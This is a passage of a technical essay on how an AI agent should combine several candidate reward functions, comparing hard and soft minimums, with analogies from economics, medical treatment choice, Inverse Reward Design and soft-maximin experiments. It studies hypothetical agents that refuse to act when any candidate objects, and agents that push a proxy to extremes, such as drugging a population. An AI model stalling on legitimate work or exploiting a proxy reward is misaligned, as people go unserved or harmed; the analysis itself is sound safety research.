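Armstrong defends setting aside candidates that flip with a comparison to science. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the colour "grue", which roughly means green until some date and blue afterwards. All the emeralds found so far are grue as well as green, but nobody expects emeralds to turn blue. Armstrong told AXRP that people should treat values the same way. A real change of mind about the balance would leave some sign, such as talk of cashing out. He added that only the concepts people's values depend on need extending, and hardly anyone cares about blockchains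 for their own sake, so the useful question is what the person wants the money for.

Leaving out unlikely candidates matters far more for the hard minimum than for averaging. If the flipped candidate has 1% of the weight and the original has 99%, the average is 98% of the original reward, so an averaging agent still pursues it. Under the hard minimum, the same flipped candidate stops the agent from acting. So although the hard minimum itself ignores weights, the designer needs some idea of them to decide which candidates are too unlikely to include.

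### Investors who stay out of the market

Economists have described the same kind of inaction among investors. An investor who has one probability for each outcome will buy at least a little of an asset if its price is below the payoff she expects. If the price is higher, she will sell it short, which means borrowing it, selling it and buying it back later. She stays out only if the price exactly equals the expected payoff. Dow and Werlang (1992), in *Uncertainty Aversion, Risk Aversion, and the Optimal Choice of Portfolio*, studied an investor who has a range of possible sets of probabilities, called priors, and judges each trade by the prior that makes it look worst.

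Let I(X) be the lowest expected payoff of the asset X under any of the investor's priors. Selling X short pays −X, so the highest expected payoff of X is −I(−X). She buys if the price is below I(X) and sells short if it is above −I(−X). At any price between the two, she does neither.

Chateauneuf and Ventura (2009), in *The no-trade interval of Dow and Werlang*, repeat an example with an asset that pays either 1 or 3. The investor puts the probability of the high payoff at no less than 0.4 and that of the low payoff at no less than 0.3, so the high payoff has a probability between 0.4 and 0.7, and the expected payoff is between 1.8 and 2.4. At a price of 2.1, the worst expected result is −0.3 whether she buys (1.8 − 2.1) or sells short (2.1 − 2.4). She stays out, as she does at every price from 1.8 to 2.4.

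The condition for inaction explains the range of prices if her priors take the place of the candidates. At a price of 2.1, a probability of 0.55 for the high payoff makes the expected payoff equal to the price, so neither buying nor selling short gains anything on average. She has a prior that makes the two equal for every price in the range, but for no price outside it. Mixing the two trades can't help, since buying and selling the same amount of an asset leaves her with no position.

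An earlier version of the paper, Dow and Werlang (1988), *Uncertainty aversion and the optimal choice of portfolio*, also shows that the range of prices at which the investor stays out widens as she becomes more averse to uncertainty. If her probability for the high payoff could be anything from 0.2 to 0.9, she would stay out at every price from 1.4 to 2.8. Allowing more probabilities corresponds to adding candidates to the list.

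Chateauneuf and Ventura work out which investors behave this way. The investor's beliefs in an event and in its opposite must never add up to more than 1 (in the example they add up to 0.7), and her utility must have constant or diminishing returns. They prove that these conditions are equivalent to two attitudes towards combining assets. If a mixture of two assets guarantees her a fixed amount, she likes that amount at least as much as the less attractive of the two assets. She also doesn't mind mixing equally attractive assets that rise and fall together. The investors who stay out of the market this way therefore also have a taste for hedging. Hedging can bring an agent out of inaction when the options offset each other's losses, as the modest option and the councils do, but the only perfect hedge between buying and selling short is to do nothing.

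The no-trade range exists because the worst-case prior changes abruptly when the investor switches from buying to selling. Investors with smoother preferences have no such range. An investor's inaction is also easier to defend than an AI's might be. She keeps her money and gives up a profit she might have made. If an AI's job is to treat the sick, inaction is much worse because patients go untreated.

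### Policy makers who ignore their data

The hard minimum has also caused problems in medicine and public policy, where researchers call it the maximin rule. A planner choosing between an existing treatment and a new one can look at trial data first, but the maximin rule may require her to keep the existing treatment whatever the data show.

Suppose the existing drug cures 50% of patients, and the new one cures either 90% or 49%. The planner considers adopting the new drug if it cures more than 70 patients in a trial of 100. If the true rate is 90%, she will almost certainly adopt it. If the rate is 49%, the trial will mislead her about seven times in a million, and adopting the drug will then lose one cure per hundred patients. Her average loss in the 49% case is therefore about one cure per 15 million patients. Never adopting the new drug gives exactly 50% in both cases, so its worst case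 is slightly better. The maximin rule selects "never adopt" for this reason, giving up a possible 40 cures per hundred patients to avoid that very small average loss.

Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026) prove this in a general setting in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*. They assume that the existing policy does worst, or arbitrarily close to worst, in situations where the new policy is no better. Keeping the existing policy regardless of the data is then a maximin choice. In those situations, no way of using the data can do better than keeping the existing policy, so no rule can have a better worst case than the existing policy.

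The assumption can fail. If the existing drug's worst case is an outbreak where it would cure only 10% of patients and the new drug would cure 40%, the maximin rule may favour the new drug. But the assumption holds automatically when the result of keeping the existing treatment is already known. *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations* (Manski, 2004) deals with that case, and an AI agent faces the same case when inaction scores 0 under every candidate. Montiel Olea and colleagues note that if both treatments could turn out arbitrarily badly, typically every rule is a maximin choice, so the criterion gives no guidance.

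Montiel Olea and colleagues study cases in which even unlimited data might not reveal whether a new policy is better, such as a government that has results from other countries and has to guess how far they apply to its own. Candidate reward functions have the same problem, since all of them fit the data so far. Montiel Olea and colleagues show that in these cases no decision rule is at least as good as another in every situation and better in some. So nobody can dismiss "ignore the data" on the ground that some other rule is never worse.

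Suppose an AI agent asks people which candidate is right and gets noisy answers. The answers change the weights, but the hard minimum doesn't use them, so the agent's behavior stays the same until the evidence removes a candidate from the list. A million people could say that they enjoy the parties and don't mind a little pestering, and C would still have its veto as long as it remained barely possible. In 1951, the statistician Leonard Savage called the criterion "ultrapessimistic" and thought it absurd that no amount of relevant evidence should change what a person does, as Manski (2019) recounts in *Econometrics for Decision Making*.

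The usual alternative is minimax regret. A choice's regret in a situation is how far it falls short of the best choice for that situation, and the rule picks the choice whose largest regret is smallest. Never adopting the new drug has a regret of 40 cures per hundred patients if the new drug is good. Following the trial has almost no regret either way, so the planner does that. Manski reports that in common trial designs, the rule comes close to choosing the treatment with the better average result.

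Minimax regret has problems of its own. The statistician Herman Chernoff objected in 1954 that removing an unattractive option can change which of the remaining options the rule selects. Manski answers that this matters only if it makes people worse off, and that no other option does at least as well as a unique minimax-regret choice in every situation. Researchers also disagree about whether the rule can ignore evidence. Giovanni Parmigiani described relevant experiments that a minimax-regret agent would never pay to see, but Sadler (2015) concluded that the rule is less vulnerable to this criticism than Parmigiani had suggested. Manski describes one case, due to Jörg Stoye, where the rule ignores a trial entirely. Patients differ along a continuous scale, and the planner assumes nothing about how the response to treatment varies along it. No two patients are exactly alike, so the planner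 can learn nothing about one from another's results.

Montiel Olea and colleagues find that when the data leave enough doubt about whether the new policy helps, infinitely many rules tie for the smallest maximum regret. All of these rules sometimes give the new policy to only part of the population, a hedge much like the mixture of parties and councils.

Minimax regret would also get the agent in the original three-option example to act. The best available values are 30 under A, 20 under B and 0 under C. The largest regret is 30 for doing nothing, 27 for the modest option and 10 for the extreme option, so the agent picks the extreme option. If it can randomize, it picks the extreme option 73% of the time and the modest one otherwise.

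## Where the minimum is applied, and when softening ends inaction

So far, each option has had a single value under each candidate. A real agent takes many steps with uncertain results, so the designer also has to choose what to take the minimum over. She can combine the candidates' rewards at every step and add up the results (the per-step rule). She can add up each candidate's rewards over a trajectory, meaning a whole course of events, and combine the totals (the per-trajectory rule). Or she can take a policy, meaning a complete plan for how to act, work out its expected total under each candidate, and combine those expectations (the per-policy rule).

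Where the minimum is applied has a large effect on inaction. Under the per-policy rule, an agent that can randomize and uses a soft minimum with a finite β does nothing only if the plain weighted average also favours doing nothing.

### Steps, trajectories and policies

Suppose the agent has two days. On each day it can throw the parties (the modest option, worth 3, 2 and −0.5 under A, B and C) or hold the council meetings (worth −1, 1 and 4). With the hard minimum, its plans score as follows under the three rules.

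| Plan | Per step | Per trajectory | Per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing on either day | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Parties on both days | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Parties on one day, councils on the other | −1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Toss a coin: parties on both days or councils on both | −1.5 | −1.5 | 2 |

One day of each gives the candidates totals of 2, 3 and 3.5, so every candidate gains. The per-step rule doesn't reflect this because it counts C's loss on the first day and A's loss on the second, and a candidate's gain on one day can't offset its loss on the other.

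The other two rules score the coin toss differently. The toss leads either to two days of parties, with totals of 6, 4 and −1, or to two days of councils, with totals of −2, 2 and 8. The per-trajectory rule takes the worst value in each case, −1 or −2, and averages them. The per-policy rule averages first, which gives 2, 3 and 3.5 again, and then takes the minimum. Only this rule rewards hedging by randomizing.

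People could reasonably disagree about whether a coin toss deserves that credit. Someone who gets only one run may care about the result of that run rather than the average over many. Hayes, Reymond and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Monte Carlo Tree Search for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, take a similar approach to planning for agents with several objectives, using an algorithm that learns how good the results of individual runs are likely to be. On the other hand, if one candidate is the true reward function, a designer who normally judges policies by expected reward has no obvious reason to judge this one differently.

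The agent also has to follow the result of the coin toss. Once the toss has come up for parties, two days of parties score −1, so an agent that rescored its plans then would cancel the parties.

With the hard minimum, the per-step rule is always at least as cautious as the per-trajectory rule, because a sum of minimums can't exceed the minimum of the sums. This isn't always true of the soft minimum. At β = 1, two days of parties score 0.98 under the per-step rule, which adds 0.49 for each day, but only 0.09 under the per-trajectory rule, which applies the soft minimum to the two-day totals of 6, 4 and −1.

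The general reason is simple. If an option's value xᵢ arrives in n equal steps, the per-step score is

n × [ −(1/β) ln Σ pᵢ exp(−βxᵢ/n) ],

which is the soft minimum of the whole option with sharpness β/n. Cutting the work into more steps therefore makes the agent less cautious. At β = 1 the agent picks the modest option over the extreme one if each happens all at once. If each is spread over twelve or more equal steps, the agent picks the extreme one, since 1/12 is below the threshold of 0.088. A designer who uses the per-step rule would have to raise β in proportion to the number of steps, and also prevent the agent from choosing how finely to divide its work.

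### The planners of Inverse Reward Design

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, had to choose between the per-step and per-trajectory rules when they built a cautious robot. Their robot treats the reward function its designer wrote as evidence about what the designer wants. In their example, an engineer, Alice, expects a robot to encounter grass and dirt, and rewards it for reaching a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She never thinks of lava. Any weight on lava would have produced the same behavior in the lava-free world she imagined, so the robot should regard all such weights as plausible. The robot assumes that designers tend to write reward functions that work well in the training environment, and uses this assumption to assign a probability to each possible true reward function.

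The robot then samples reward functions according to those probabilities, and these samples are its candidates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that averaging the candidates would make the sampling pointless, because an agent that maximizes expected reward behaves exactly as if it were certain that the average reward function was correct. They used the hard minimum instead.

Preliminary tests compared two ways of applying the minimum. In one, the robot looks for the trajectory with the highest total reward under the worst sampled candidate for that trajectory. In the other, it uses the worst candidate at each time step, which can differ from one square of the map to the next. The per-step version was substantially more robust.

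They attribute the per-step version's advantage to sampling. With that version, one sampled candidate that penalizes lava is enough to keep the robot off lava, and another can do the same for a different terrain. With the per-trajectory version, a single candidate has to penalize all the dangerous terrains, and a small sample may not contain one that does. If they are right, the advantage comes from having an incomplete sample, and a designer with a fuller one would have less reason to give up hedging over time.

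The main experiment used training maps that were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and test maps in which lava replaced 5% of the terrain. The cautious robot touched lava less often than one that took Alice's reward literally. This held even when the robot had no label for lava and saw only raw sensor readings, although avoiding lava was much harder for every method when the reward depended on a classifier with labels only for grass, dirt and target. In another version, lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. The literal robot tended to go to the lava if it was closer, while the cautious one went to a target on which both sensors agreed.

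The planner also needed a reference point, because the zero of a feature is usually arbitrary. If the designers shift the features so that one action scores 0 under every candidate, the robot will choose that action unless another beats it under every candidate, so a single candidate can again veto an alternative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three baselines: the starting state, the average features seen in training, and a measure of how much reward the map offers overall. With the starting state as zero, the robot tends to stay where it is when the candidates disagree strongly. The training average worked best, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), which builds on the method, describes the same choices between states, trajectories and baseline features.

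Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that the robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, and would walk around a giant pot of gold that its designer had never mentioned. They expect the robot will make better use of its uncertainty by asking the designer.

### Acting a little

A soft minimum under the per-policy rule behaves differently from either planner. If the agent throws the parties with probability λ and otherwise does nothing, the expected values are 3λ, 2λ and −0.5λ. The table shows the scores at β = 3, where the agent would do nothing if it could choose only λ = 0 or λ = 1.

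| Chance of acting | Average | Soft minimum (β = 3) | Hard minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.50 | −0.13 | −0.50 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.11 | −0.25 |
| 25% | 0.38 | 0.17 | −0.13 |
| 10% | 0.15 | 0.12 | −0.05 |
| 1% | 0.0150 | 0.0147 | −0.0050 |

The hard minimum is negative however small the chance is. The soft minimum turns positive, because at small λ it is approximately

λm − (β/2)λ²V,

where m and V are again the option's weighted average and its variance across candidates. The gain grows in proportion to λ and the penalty in proportion to λ². Halving the chance of acting halves the gain but quarters the penalty, so if m is positive, a small enough chance always beats doing nothing.

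The converse also holds. The opponent can leave the candidates' weights unchanged without penalty, so the soft minimum is never higher than the weighted average. If every option has a weighted average of 0 or less, so does every mixture, and no mixture can beat inaction. Inaction is therefore a best choice under any finite β if and only if it is a best choice under the weighted average.

Under the hard minimum, the agent does nothing if any set of weights makes inaction the best choice, but under the soft minimum the designer's own weights must do so. When the agent does nothing, every candidate gives a value of 0, so the effective weights equal the original ones and the first small step scores the same as it would under the average. In the original example, with A and B sharing the rest of the weight equally, the agent does nothing only if the designer gives C at least 83%. If C has a weight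 of one in a million, the agent always throws the parties up to β of about 5.8 and sometimes throws them at higher β, whereas under the hard minimum it never does.

For the modest option with equal weights, the best chance of acting has a simple form. The score depends on λ and β mainly through their product:

score = −(1/β) ln [ (exp(−3βλ) + exp(−2βλ) + exp(0.5βλ)) / 3 ].

The 1/β in front doesn't affect which λ is best, so the best λ keeps βλ at a fixed value. Setting the derivative to zero gives βλ ≈ 0.77. Up to β = 0.77 the agent acts for certain. Beyond that it acts with probability 0.77/β, and its score is 0.52/β. It acts about a quarter of the time at β = 3, 7.7% of the time at β = 10, and about once in 1,300 chances at β = 1,000. The probability never reaches zero, but at β = 1,000 it is so small that an observer might reasonably describe the agent as inactive.

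If the agent can also include the extreme option in its lottery, its choices change at the other end of the range too.

| β | One option only | Free to randomize |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.044 | Extreme | Extreme |
| 0.044 to 0.088 | Extreme | Mix of extreme and modest |
| 0.088 to 0.51 | Modest | Mix of extreme and modest |
| 0.51 to 0.77 | Modest | Modest |
| 0.77 to 2.19 | Modest | Modest with probability 0.77/β |
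| Above 2.19 | Nothing | Modest with probability 0.77/β |

At β = 0.1, for example, the agent chooses the extreme option with a probability of about 39%. Randomizing removes the upper limit on the useful range of β, but it raises the lower limit from 0.088 to about 0.51.

The result is more troubling if the extreme option is the only alternative to doing nothing. Its weighted average is 13.3, so at every finite β the agent chooses it with a probability of about 0.045/β. At β = 10, the agent has about a 1 in 220 chance of putting the whole population on mood drugs. The loss allowance from the soft minimum still holds, but under the per-policy rule it limits only the *expected* loss to C. It does not limit what happens to people if the agent does choose the extreme option.

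### When inaction comes back

Under the per-trajectory rule, randomizing doesn't help. Acting with probability λ scores λ times the soft minimum of the whole option, which is highest at λ = 1 if that soft minimum is positive and at λ = 0 if it is negative. The agent therefore throws the parties for certain until β reaches about 2.19, and then stops entirely. The threshold is the same if the designer takes one exponential average over both outcomes and candidates, so that a single temperature also covers ordinary risk.

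An agent that uses the per-trajectory rule can still avoid inaction by taking a smaller action. If it can hold parties a tenth of the size, and these are worth a tenth as much under every candidate, the values in each outcome shrink and the same argument applies. Above 2.19, the agent does nothing only if it can neither shrink the action nor gain by randomizing.

For many actions, the reward doesn't shrink in proportion to the size of the action. Suppose that setting up any party, however small, reduces the reward by 0.05 under every candidate. The best small party then scores 0.52/β − 0.05, which is negative when β is above about 10. A lottery avoids this under the per-policy rule, because the set-up penalty applies only when the agent acts. A candidate might also penalize large and small interventions equally, for instance because it rewards people never having an AI interfere with them.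 Shrinking the parties would then reduce the gains under the other candidates without reducing the loss under that one.

The result also requires a lower limit on the candidates' values, which a finite list guarantees. Suppose there are infinitely many candidates, and candidate i has weight 1/2ⁱ and gives an option the value 10 − i². The weighted average is 4, so an averaging agent would act. But exp(βλi²) eventually grows faster than 2ⁱ, so the sum inside the soft minimum is infinite for any positive λ and β, and the agent does nothing at any temperature. Armstrong points out that the list of candidates can be enormous. Long lists whose remote members give very low values will push the agent towards smaller and smaller actions, even if they never quite stop it.

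### First-order and second-order aversion

Economists distinguish between a penalty that shrinks in proportion to the stakes and one that shrinks with their square. Uzi Segal and Avia Spivak drew this distinction in *First order versus second order risk aversion* (1990), using a gamble with an average payoff of zero, multiplied by a size t. The risk premium is what someone would pay to avoid the gamble. For small gambles, her risk aversion is first-order if the premium is proportional to t, and second-order if it is proportional to t². In *First-order risk aversion and non-differentiability* (1996), Segal and Spivak proved that first-order risk aversion is equivalent to a kink, a point where the slope changes abruptly, in some of the functions that describe her preferences close to a given choice.

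The hard minimum's penalty is first-order in the size of the action. For the modest option at size t, it subtracts 2t from the average gain of 1.5t, so the score is negative at every size. The soft minimum subtracts about 1.08βt². At t = 0.1 and β = 1, the average gain is 0.15, and the penalty is 0.2 under the hard minimum but 0.011 under the soft minimum. The hard minimum has a kink at inaction, because all the candidates tie there and the slightest move makes one of them the worst. Softening the minimum rounds off this kink, which removes the agent's reason to stay still.

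The smooth ambiguity model, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published in 2005, applies the same idea to people who are unsure about probabilities. A person in the model considers several sets of probabilities. She calculates her expected utility under each, applies a curved function to each result, and averages them using her own weights. If the function is −exp(−βx), she ranks her options exactly as the soft minimum does, with sets of probabilities in place of candidate reward functions. Since the function applies to *expected* utilities, the model corresponds to the per-policy rule. As β grows, the model approaches the worst-case rule of the investor who stays out of the market.

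That investor's expected payoff was between 1.8 and 2.4, and at a price of 2.0 she neither bought nor sold. If she instead gives half the weight to each extreme and uses a soft minimum, each unit is worth 0.4 at the high payoff and −0.2 at the low one, and she buys about 1.16/β units. She stays out of the market only if the price is exactly 2.1, her weighted average payoff.

### Which rules an ordinary reward function can express

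An ordinary reward function is Markovian, meaning that it gives a number for each state and action without regard to what happened before. Most methods of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) rely on this property. Under the per-step rule, the designer applies the soft minimum to the candidates' rewards for each state and action, which produces a single Markovian reward function on which she can train an agent in the usual way. This convenience is probably a good part of the rule's appeal.

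The per-policy rule doesn't produce a single reward function. Skalse and Abate's theorem applies directly to it, since they prove that a single reward function can reproduce a rule for combining rewards only if the rule ranks policies by a fixed weighted sum of those rewards. For the hard minimum they give the exact exception. A single reward function can rank policies as the hard minimum does only if one candidate gives every policy its lowest expected total, in which case only that candidate matters. They note that the theorem is close to a 1955 result in ethics by the economist John Harsanyi, who showed that if a group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. Hedging by randomizing doesn't break Harsanyi's condition, but the hard minimum does break his assumption that the group itself maximizes an expected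 utility.

The theorem relevant to the per-trajectory rule is about transforming a single reward function's total. Skalse and Abate show that if two reward functions rank all trajectories in the same order, each total is a rescaled and shifted version of the other. They assume a discount factor (the number by which an agent multiplies rewards for each step of delay) of at least 0.5, which nearly all practical systems use. So no reward function has a total equal to −exp(αG), where G is another reward function's total and α isn't zero.

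Suppose one candidate reward function scores trajectories by G and the other gives 0 to everything. The per-trajectory soft minimum then rises with G, but by less and less as G grows. If a reward function's total matched this soft minimum, it would rank trajectories in the same order as G without being a rescaled version of G, which the theorem rules out.

Skalse and Abate allow one exception. If the environment is shaped like a tree, so that only one path leads to each state, and the agent earns no more reward after it reaches the end of a branch, the designer can transform the totals however she likes. But she then needs to know the environment in detail, and her reward function will mean something else in a different environment.

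They also prove that no Markovian reward function makes a randomized policy, such as playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, the only optimal one. If an optimal policy mixes two actions, each must be optimal by itself, so always choosing one of them is just as good. An agent that should throw the parties a quarter of the time therefore can't learn this from an ordinary reward function, which at best would leave it indifferent. The designer could reward a fixed, non-random policy by giving 0 for its actions and −1 for any others, but she would have to work out which policy is best before training starts.

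### Experiments with soft maximin agents

Benjamin Smith, Robert Klassert and Roland Pihlakas tested several softened minimums in small simulated worlds. They presented the work at a 2021 workshop, in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, and extended it in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches* (2021). Their agents had two known objectives, a primary one for finishing the task and an alignment one that penalized side effects. These objectives correspond to the candidate reward functions, except that both were correct.

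Each agent passed its estimate for each objective through a curved function and added up the results. Exponential loss aversion (ELA) uses 1 − exp(−x). The sum of these values is highest when the sum of exp(−x) is lowest, so ELA ranks actions exactly as an equal-weight soft minimum with β = 1 does. Split-function exp-log loss aversion (SFELLA) uses the same curve for losses but ln(x + 1) for gains, so that large gains keep some influence. LELA adds a linear term to the exponential, and SEBA penalizes side effects by their square. All four functions are smooth at zero, so none has a kink at inaction.

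The main comparison was with a threshold-based agent from earlier work by Peter Vamplew and colleagues, which brings the alignment objective up to a set level before pursuing the primary one. According to Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, Vamplew's group found that this agent sometimes stopped doing anything useful during learning when the risk of crossing the threshold was too high.

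The agents learned four tasks:

- In BreakableBottles, the agent carries bottles along a corridor and has a 10% chance of dropping one on a square if it holds two. A dropped bottle breaks.
- UnbreakableBottles is the same, except that the agent can pick dropped bottles up again.
- In Sokoban, a box blocks the way to the goal. The quick route pushes it into a corner for good, and a longer route lets the agent undo the push.
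- In Doors, the agent can leave doors open behind it (6 moves), close them (8 moves), or walk around (10 moves).

Each agent trained for 5,000 episodes, and the researchers repeated this 100 times. They measured a combined score that penalized side effects, weighting them 10 to 50 times as heavily as the primary objective, depending on the task. After training, the best of the new functions and the threshold agent scored nearly the same. The agents differed in how many mistakes they made while learning, and the table shows their average scores over that period.

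| Task | Plain sum | SFELLA | Threshold agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BreakableBottles | 1.48 | 6.54 | 1.81 |
| Doors | −0.47 | 4.38 | 3.87 |
| Sokoban | −14.97 | −10.29 | 10.76 |
| UnbreakableBottles | 28.76 | 27.99 | 27.09 |

SFELLA beat the threshold agent on three of the four tasks, by a wide margin on one, but did very badly on Sokoban. The plain sum won narrowly on UnbreakableBottles, where mistakes are reversible and caution helps little. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the new functions because the threshold had been tuned to these tasks. Smith and colleagues also describe the weights in the combined score as arbitrary.

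SFELLA's score on Sokoban depended on the scale of the side-effect penalties, and no single scale suited both Sokoban and BreakableBottles. When the researchers multiplied the penalties by ten, its Sokoban score rose from −10.29 to 10.92, slightly better than the threshold agent's. The same change lowered its BreakableBottles score from 6.54 to 4.44, and multiplying by a hundred lowered it to −3.49.

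ELA, the closest of these functions to the soft minimum, was much more sensitive. The workshop paper reports ELA's scores from a separate set of runs in which the researchers multiplied the *primary* reward.

| Task | ELA, original scale | ELA, ×10 | ELA, ×100 | Threshold agent, ×100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BreakableBottles | 4.61 | −8.68 | −16.27 | 2.04 |
| Doors | 3.20 | −23.89 | −27.93 | 4.01 |
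| Sokoban | 10.55 | 0.32 | −1.71 | 9.90 |
| UnbreakableBottles | 18.07 | 7.61 | 1.88 | 27.41 |

At the original scale, ELA did better than the threshold agent on BreakableBottles (4.61 against 2.55) and nearly as well on Sokoban. But its curve flattens quickly for gains. A gain of 5 counts as 0.993 and a gain of 500 counts as 1, so a learning agent with noisy estimates can hardly tell them apart. Losses grow exponentially, so after the rescaling even a routine cost such as the penalty for each move could outweigh a broken bottle. This is probably why the scores fell so far, although the researchers discuss only the flattening. The change of units caused this drop even though the designers knew both objectives exactly.

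A second experiment tested something close to the per-step rule. The researchers applied the curves to each reward as it arrived, instead of to the agent's estimates of future totals. SFELLA lost its advantage on BreakableBottles and did much worse than the threshold agent on Doors. The two methods can give different results even in the long run, because transforming each reward and then adding isn't the same as adding first and then transforming. Two penalties of 1 count as −3.4 if the agent transforms each one, and as −6.4 if it adds them first. So Smith and colleagues can't be right in general when they argue that the methods should agree in the long run and differ only in how fast the agent learns. They also observe that transforming the rewards makes an agent react more to rare large penalties than to frequent small ones, and suggest that avoiding the large penalties may have stopped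 it from exploring.

The third experiment tested whether smoothness itself helps. The researchers rounded the estimates before applying the curves, so the agents' inputs changed only in steps. On BreakableBottles, SFELLA scored 6.61 when the side-effect estimates were rounded to the nearest 0.01, 4.08 to the nearest 1, and 1.39 to the nearest 100. The threshold agent scored 1.82. SFELLA's advantage on that task therefore seems to come from responding to small changes, which the threshold agent can't do.

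These experiments used only two objectives, so they did not test whether softening prevents inaction when there are many. Smith and colleagues argue in the workshop paper that with dozens of objectives, an agent using the hard minimum would usually do nothing, while one using a softened rule should act more without much extra risk. They also suggest that the agent ask a human mentor when the curved rule blocks an action that the plain sum would have chosen and no other plan is available.

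The 2022 paper also uses a foraging world to compare SFELLA with MORE, an earlier method whose −exp(−x) curve gives the same ranking as ELA. The two agents performed similarly at first. When the researchers added a resource that didn't run out, the SFELLA agent collected more of it than the MORE agent did and gave up very little of the original resource.

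## How softening brings proxy maximization back

Softening the minimum ends inaction because it lets gains under some candidates outweigh a small loss under another, but it can also let them outweigh a large loss. As β falls, the agent behaves more like an averaging agent, which will push a proxy to extremes if the proxy has enough weight or offers large enough rewards. How far β can fall before this happens depends on the size of the loss, the weight of the candidate under which it occurs, and the other candidates.

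### When a veto fails

Take an option that loses L under one candidate with weight p and gains under all the others. It beats inaction when its soft minimum is positive, which means

p exp(βL) + Σ pⱼ exp(−βxⱼ) < 1,

where the sum covers the other candidates. Larger gains push that sum towards 0 but don't change the first term. The other candidates can therefore overrule the losing one only if the first term is below 1, which requires

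β < ln(1/p)/L.

Above this threshold, no gain can outweigh the veto. The threshold is equivalent to the loss guarantee, since it is the β at which L equals the allowance T ln(1/p).

Below the threshold, a finite gain is enough to offset the loss. If there is only one other candidate, its gain has to exceed (1/β) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − p exp(βL))]. The table shows the required gain when the losing candidate has 10% of the weight and a loss of 10.

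| β | Gain that overrules the veto |
|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 2.1 |
| 0.2 | 6.2 |
| 0.23 | 25 |
| Above 0.2303 | None |

The reward needed to overrule the veto stays modest until β is close to the threshold, so a designer who sets β a little too low gets much less protection than she might expect.

The threshold rises only slowly as a candidate's weight falls, because the allowance does too. For the same loss of 10, the threshold is 0.46 for a candidate with 1% of the weight and 1.38 for one with a millionth. The size of the loss matters more than the weight. A candidate with a millionth of the weight that loses 1,000 keeps its veto until β falls below about 0.014. The soft minimum is good at blocking disasters, even unlikely ones, but weaker against moderate losses under candidates that the designer thinks improbable.

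The slow dependence on weight is less reassuring if the weights shrink very fast. A common scheme favors simplicity by halving a candidate's weight for every extra bit it takes to write down. Each bit then adds T ln 2, or about 0.69T, to the loss that the agent may impose. Armstrong expects proxies to be simpler than the goals they stand for. If the true reward takes 1,000 more bits to describe than its proxy, the agent may impose a loss of at least 693T on it, and a loss of 10 is ruled out only when β is above 69. At that setting the agent is close to the hard minimum for every candidate with a reasonable weight.

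These thresholds apply to options that the agent must either take fully or reject. Under the per-policy rule, an agent that can randomize will still take a vetoed option with some small probability if the option's weighted average is positive.

### Near-copies on the list

A designer who doesn't know how to weight the candidates may weight them equally. Each idea's share of the total weight then depends on how many versions of it happen to be on the list.

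In the running example, an agent with β = 0.3 chooses the modest option when A, B and C have equal weights. Suppose the designer adds slight variations on A, such as "happy people, measured by smiles" and "happy people, measured by surveys", and each assigns the options almost the same values as A. Once there are 46 versions of A, the agent switches to the mood drugs, even though nobody has learned anything new about what people want and C still gives the drugs the same low value.

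Near-copies of a cautious candidate cause the opposite failure. With one A, one B and eleven versions of C, the modest and extreme options both have negative averages, so the agent does nothing at any temperature.

The hard minimum ignores copies, so it has neither problem. The soft minimum can be repaired simply in principle. Three copies of a candidate with a weight of 0.1 each count for exactly as much as one with 0.3, so the designer can choose a weight for each group of near-copies and divide it among the members. But she has to decide which candidates belong together, and candidates that belong together in familiar cases may not in new ones, like the strokes in Armstrong's handwritten digits. Two versions of A may give similar rewards to parties but different rewards to drugs that make people smile without feeling anything. The right grouping therefore depends on the options, including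 any that the agent invents later.

### Choosing how much effort to make

Many actions are a matter of degree, and for these, softening the minimum changes how far the agent goes. Suppose the agent chooses an amount of effort x. The proxy reward, with weight 0.9, is x. The true reward, with weight 0.1, is x − x²/2, which is highest at x = 1 and negative beyond x = 2. An app that reminds patients to take their medicine might fit this example if the proxy counts reminders and patients get tired of them.

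The soft minimum of effort x is

x − (1/β) ln[0.9 + 0.1 exp(βx²/2)].

Setting its derivative to zero gives the best effort as the solution of

(x − 1) exp(βx²/2) = 9.

| β | Effort | True reward | Weighted average | Effective weight of the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −40 | 5.00 | 10% |
| 0.14 | 4 | −4 | 3.20 | 25% |
| 1.10 | 2 | 0 | 1.80 | 50% |
| 2.57 | 1.5 | 0.375 | 1.39 | 67% |
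| Hard minimum | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 100% |

The agent's stopping point explains the last column. At effort x, an extra unit of effort adds 1 under the proxy and 1 − x under the true reward. If w is the effective weight of the true reward, the agent stops when 1 − wx = 0, so w = 1/x. An agent that stops at an effort of 4 therefore behaves like an averaging agent that gives the true reward a 25% chance of being right.

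Even a little softness does harm here, because the true reward is positive only if β is above 1.10. If the true reward had a weight p instead of 0.1, this threshold would be ½ ln((1 − p)/p), which is 2.3 for a weight of 1% and 6.9 for a weight of one millionth. But a small β is still much better than β = 0, because at β = 0.03 the agent cuts its effort from 10 to about 6.

The soft-minimum agent also becomes more careful if the proxy offers larger rewards. Suppose the proxy values effort at 10x. An averaging agent raises its effort from 10 to 91, and the true reward falls to about −4,050. At β = 1, the soft-minimum agent lowers its effort from 2.07 to 1.006, because the proxy's values are now so high that they hardly affect the sum and nearly all of the effective weight goes to the true reward. This is one of the better arguments for the soft minimum, since a proxy's rewards may well be largest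 when the agent is exploiting a flaw in it.

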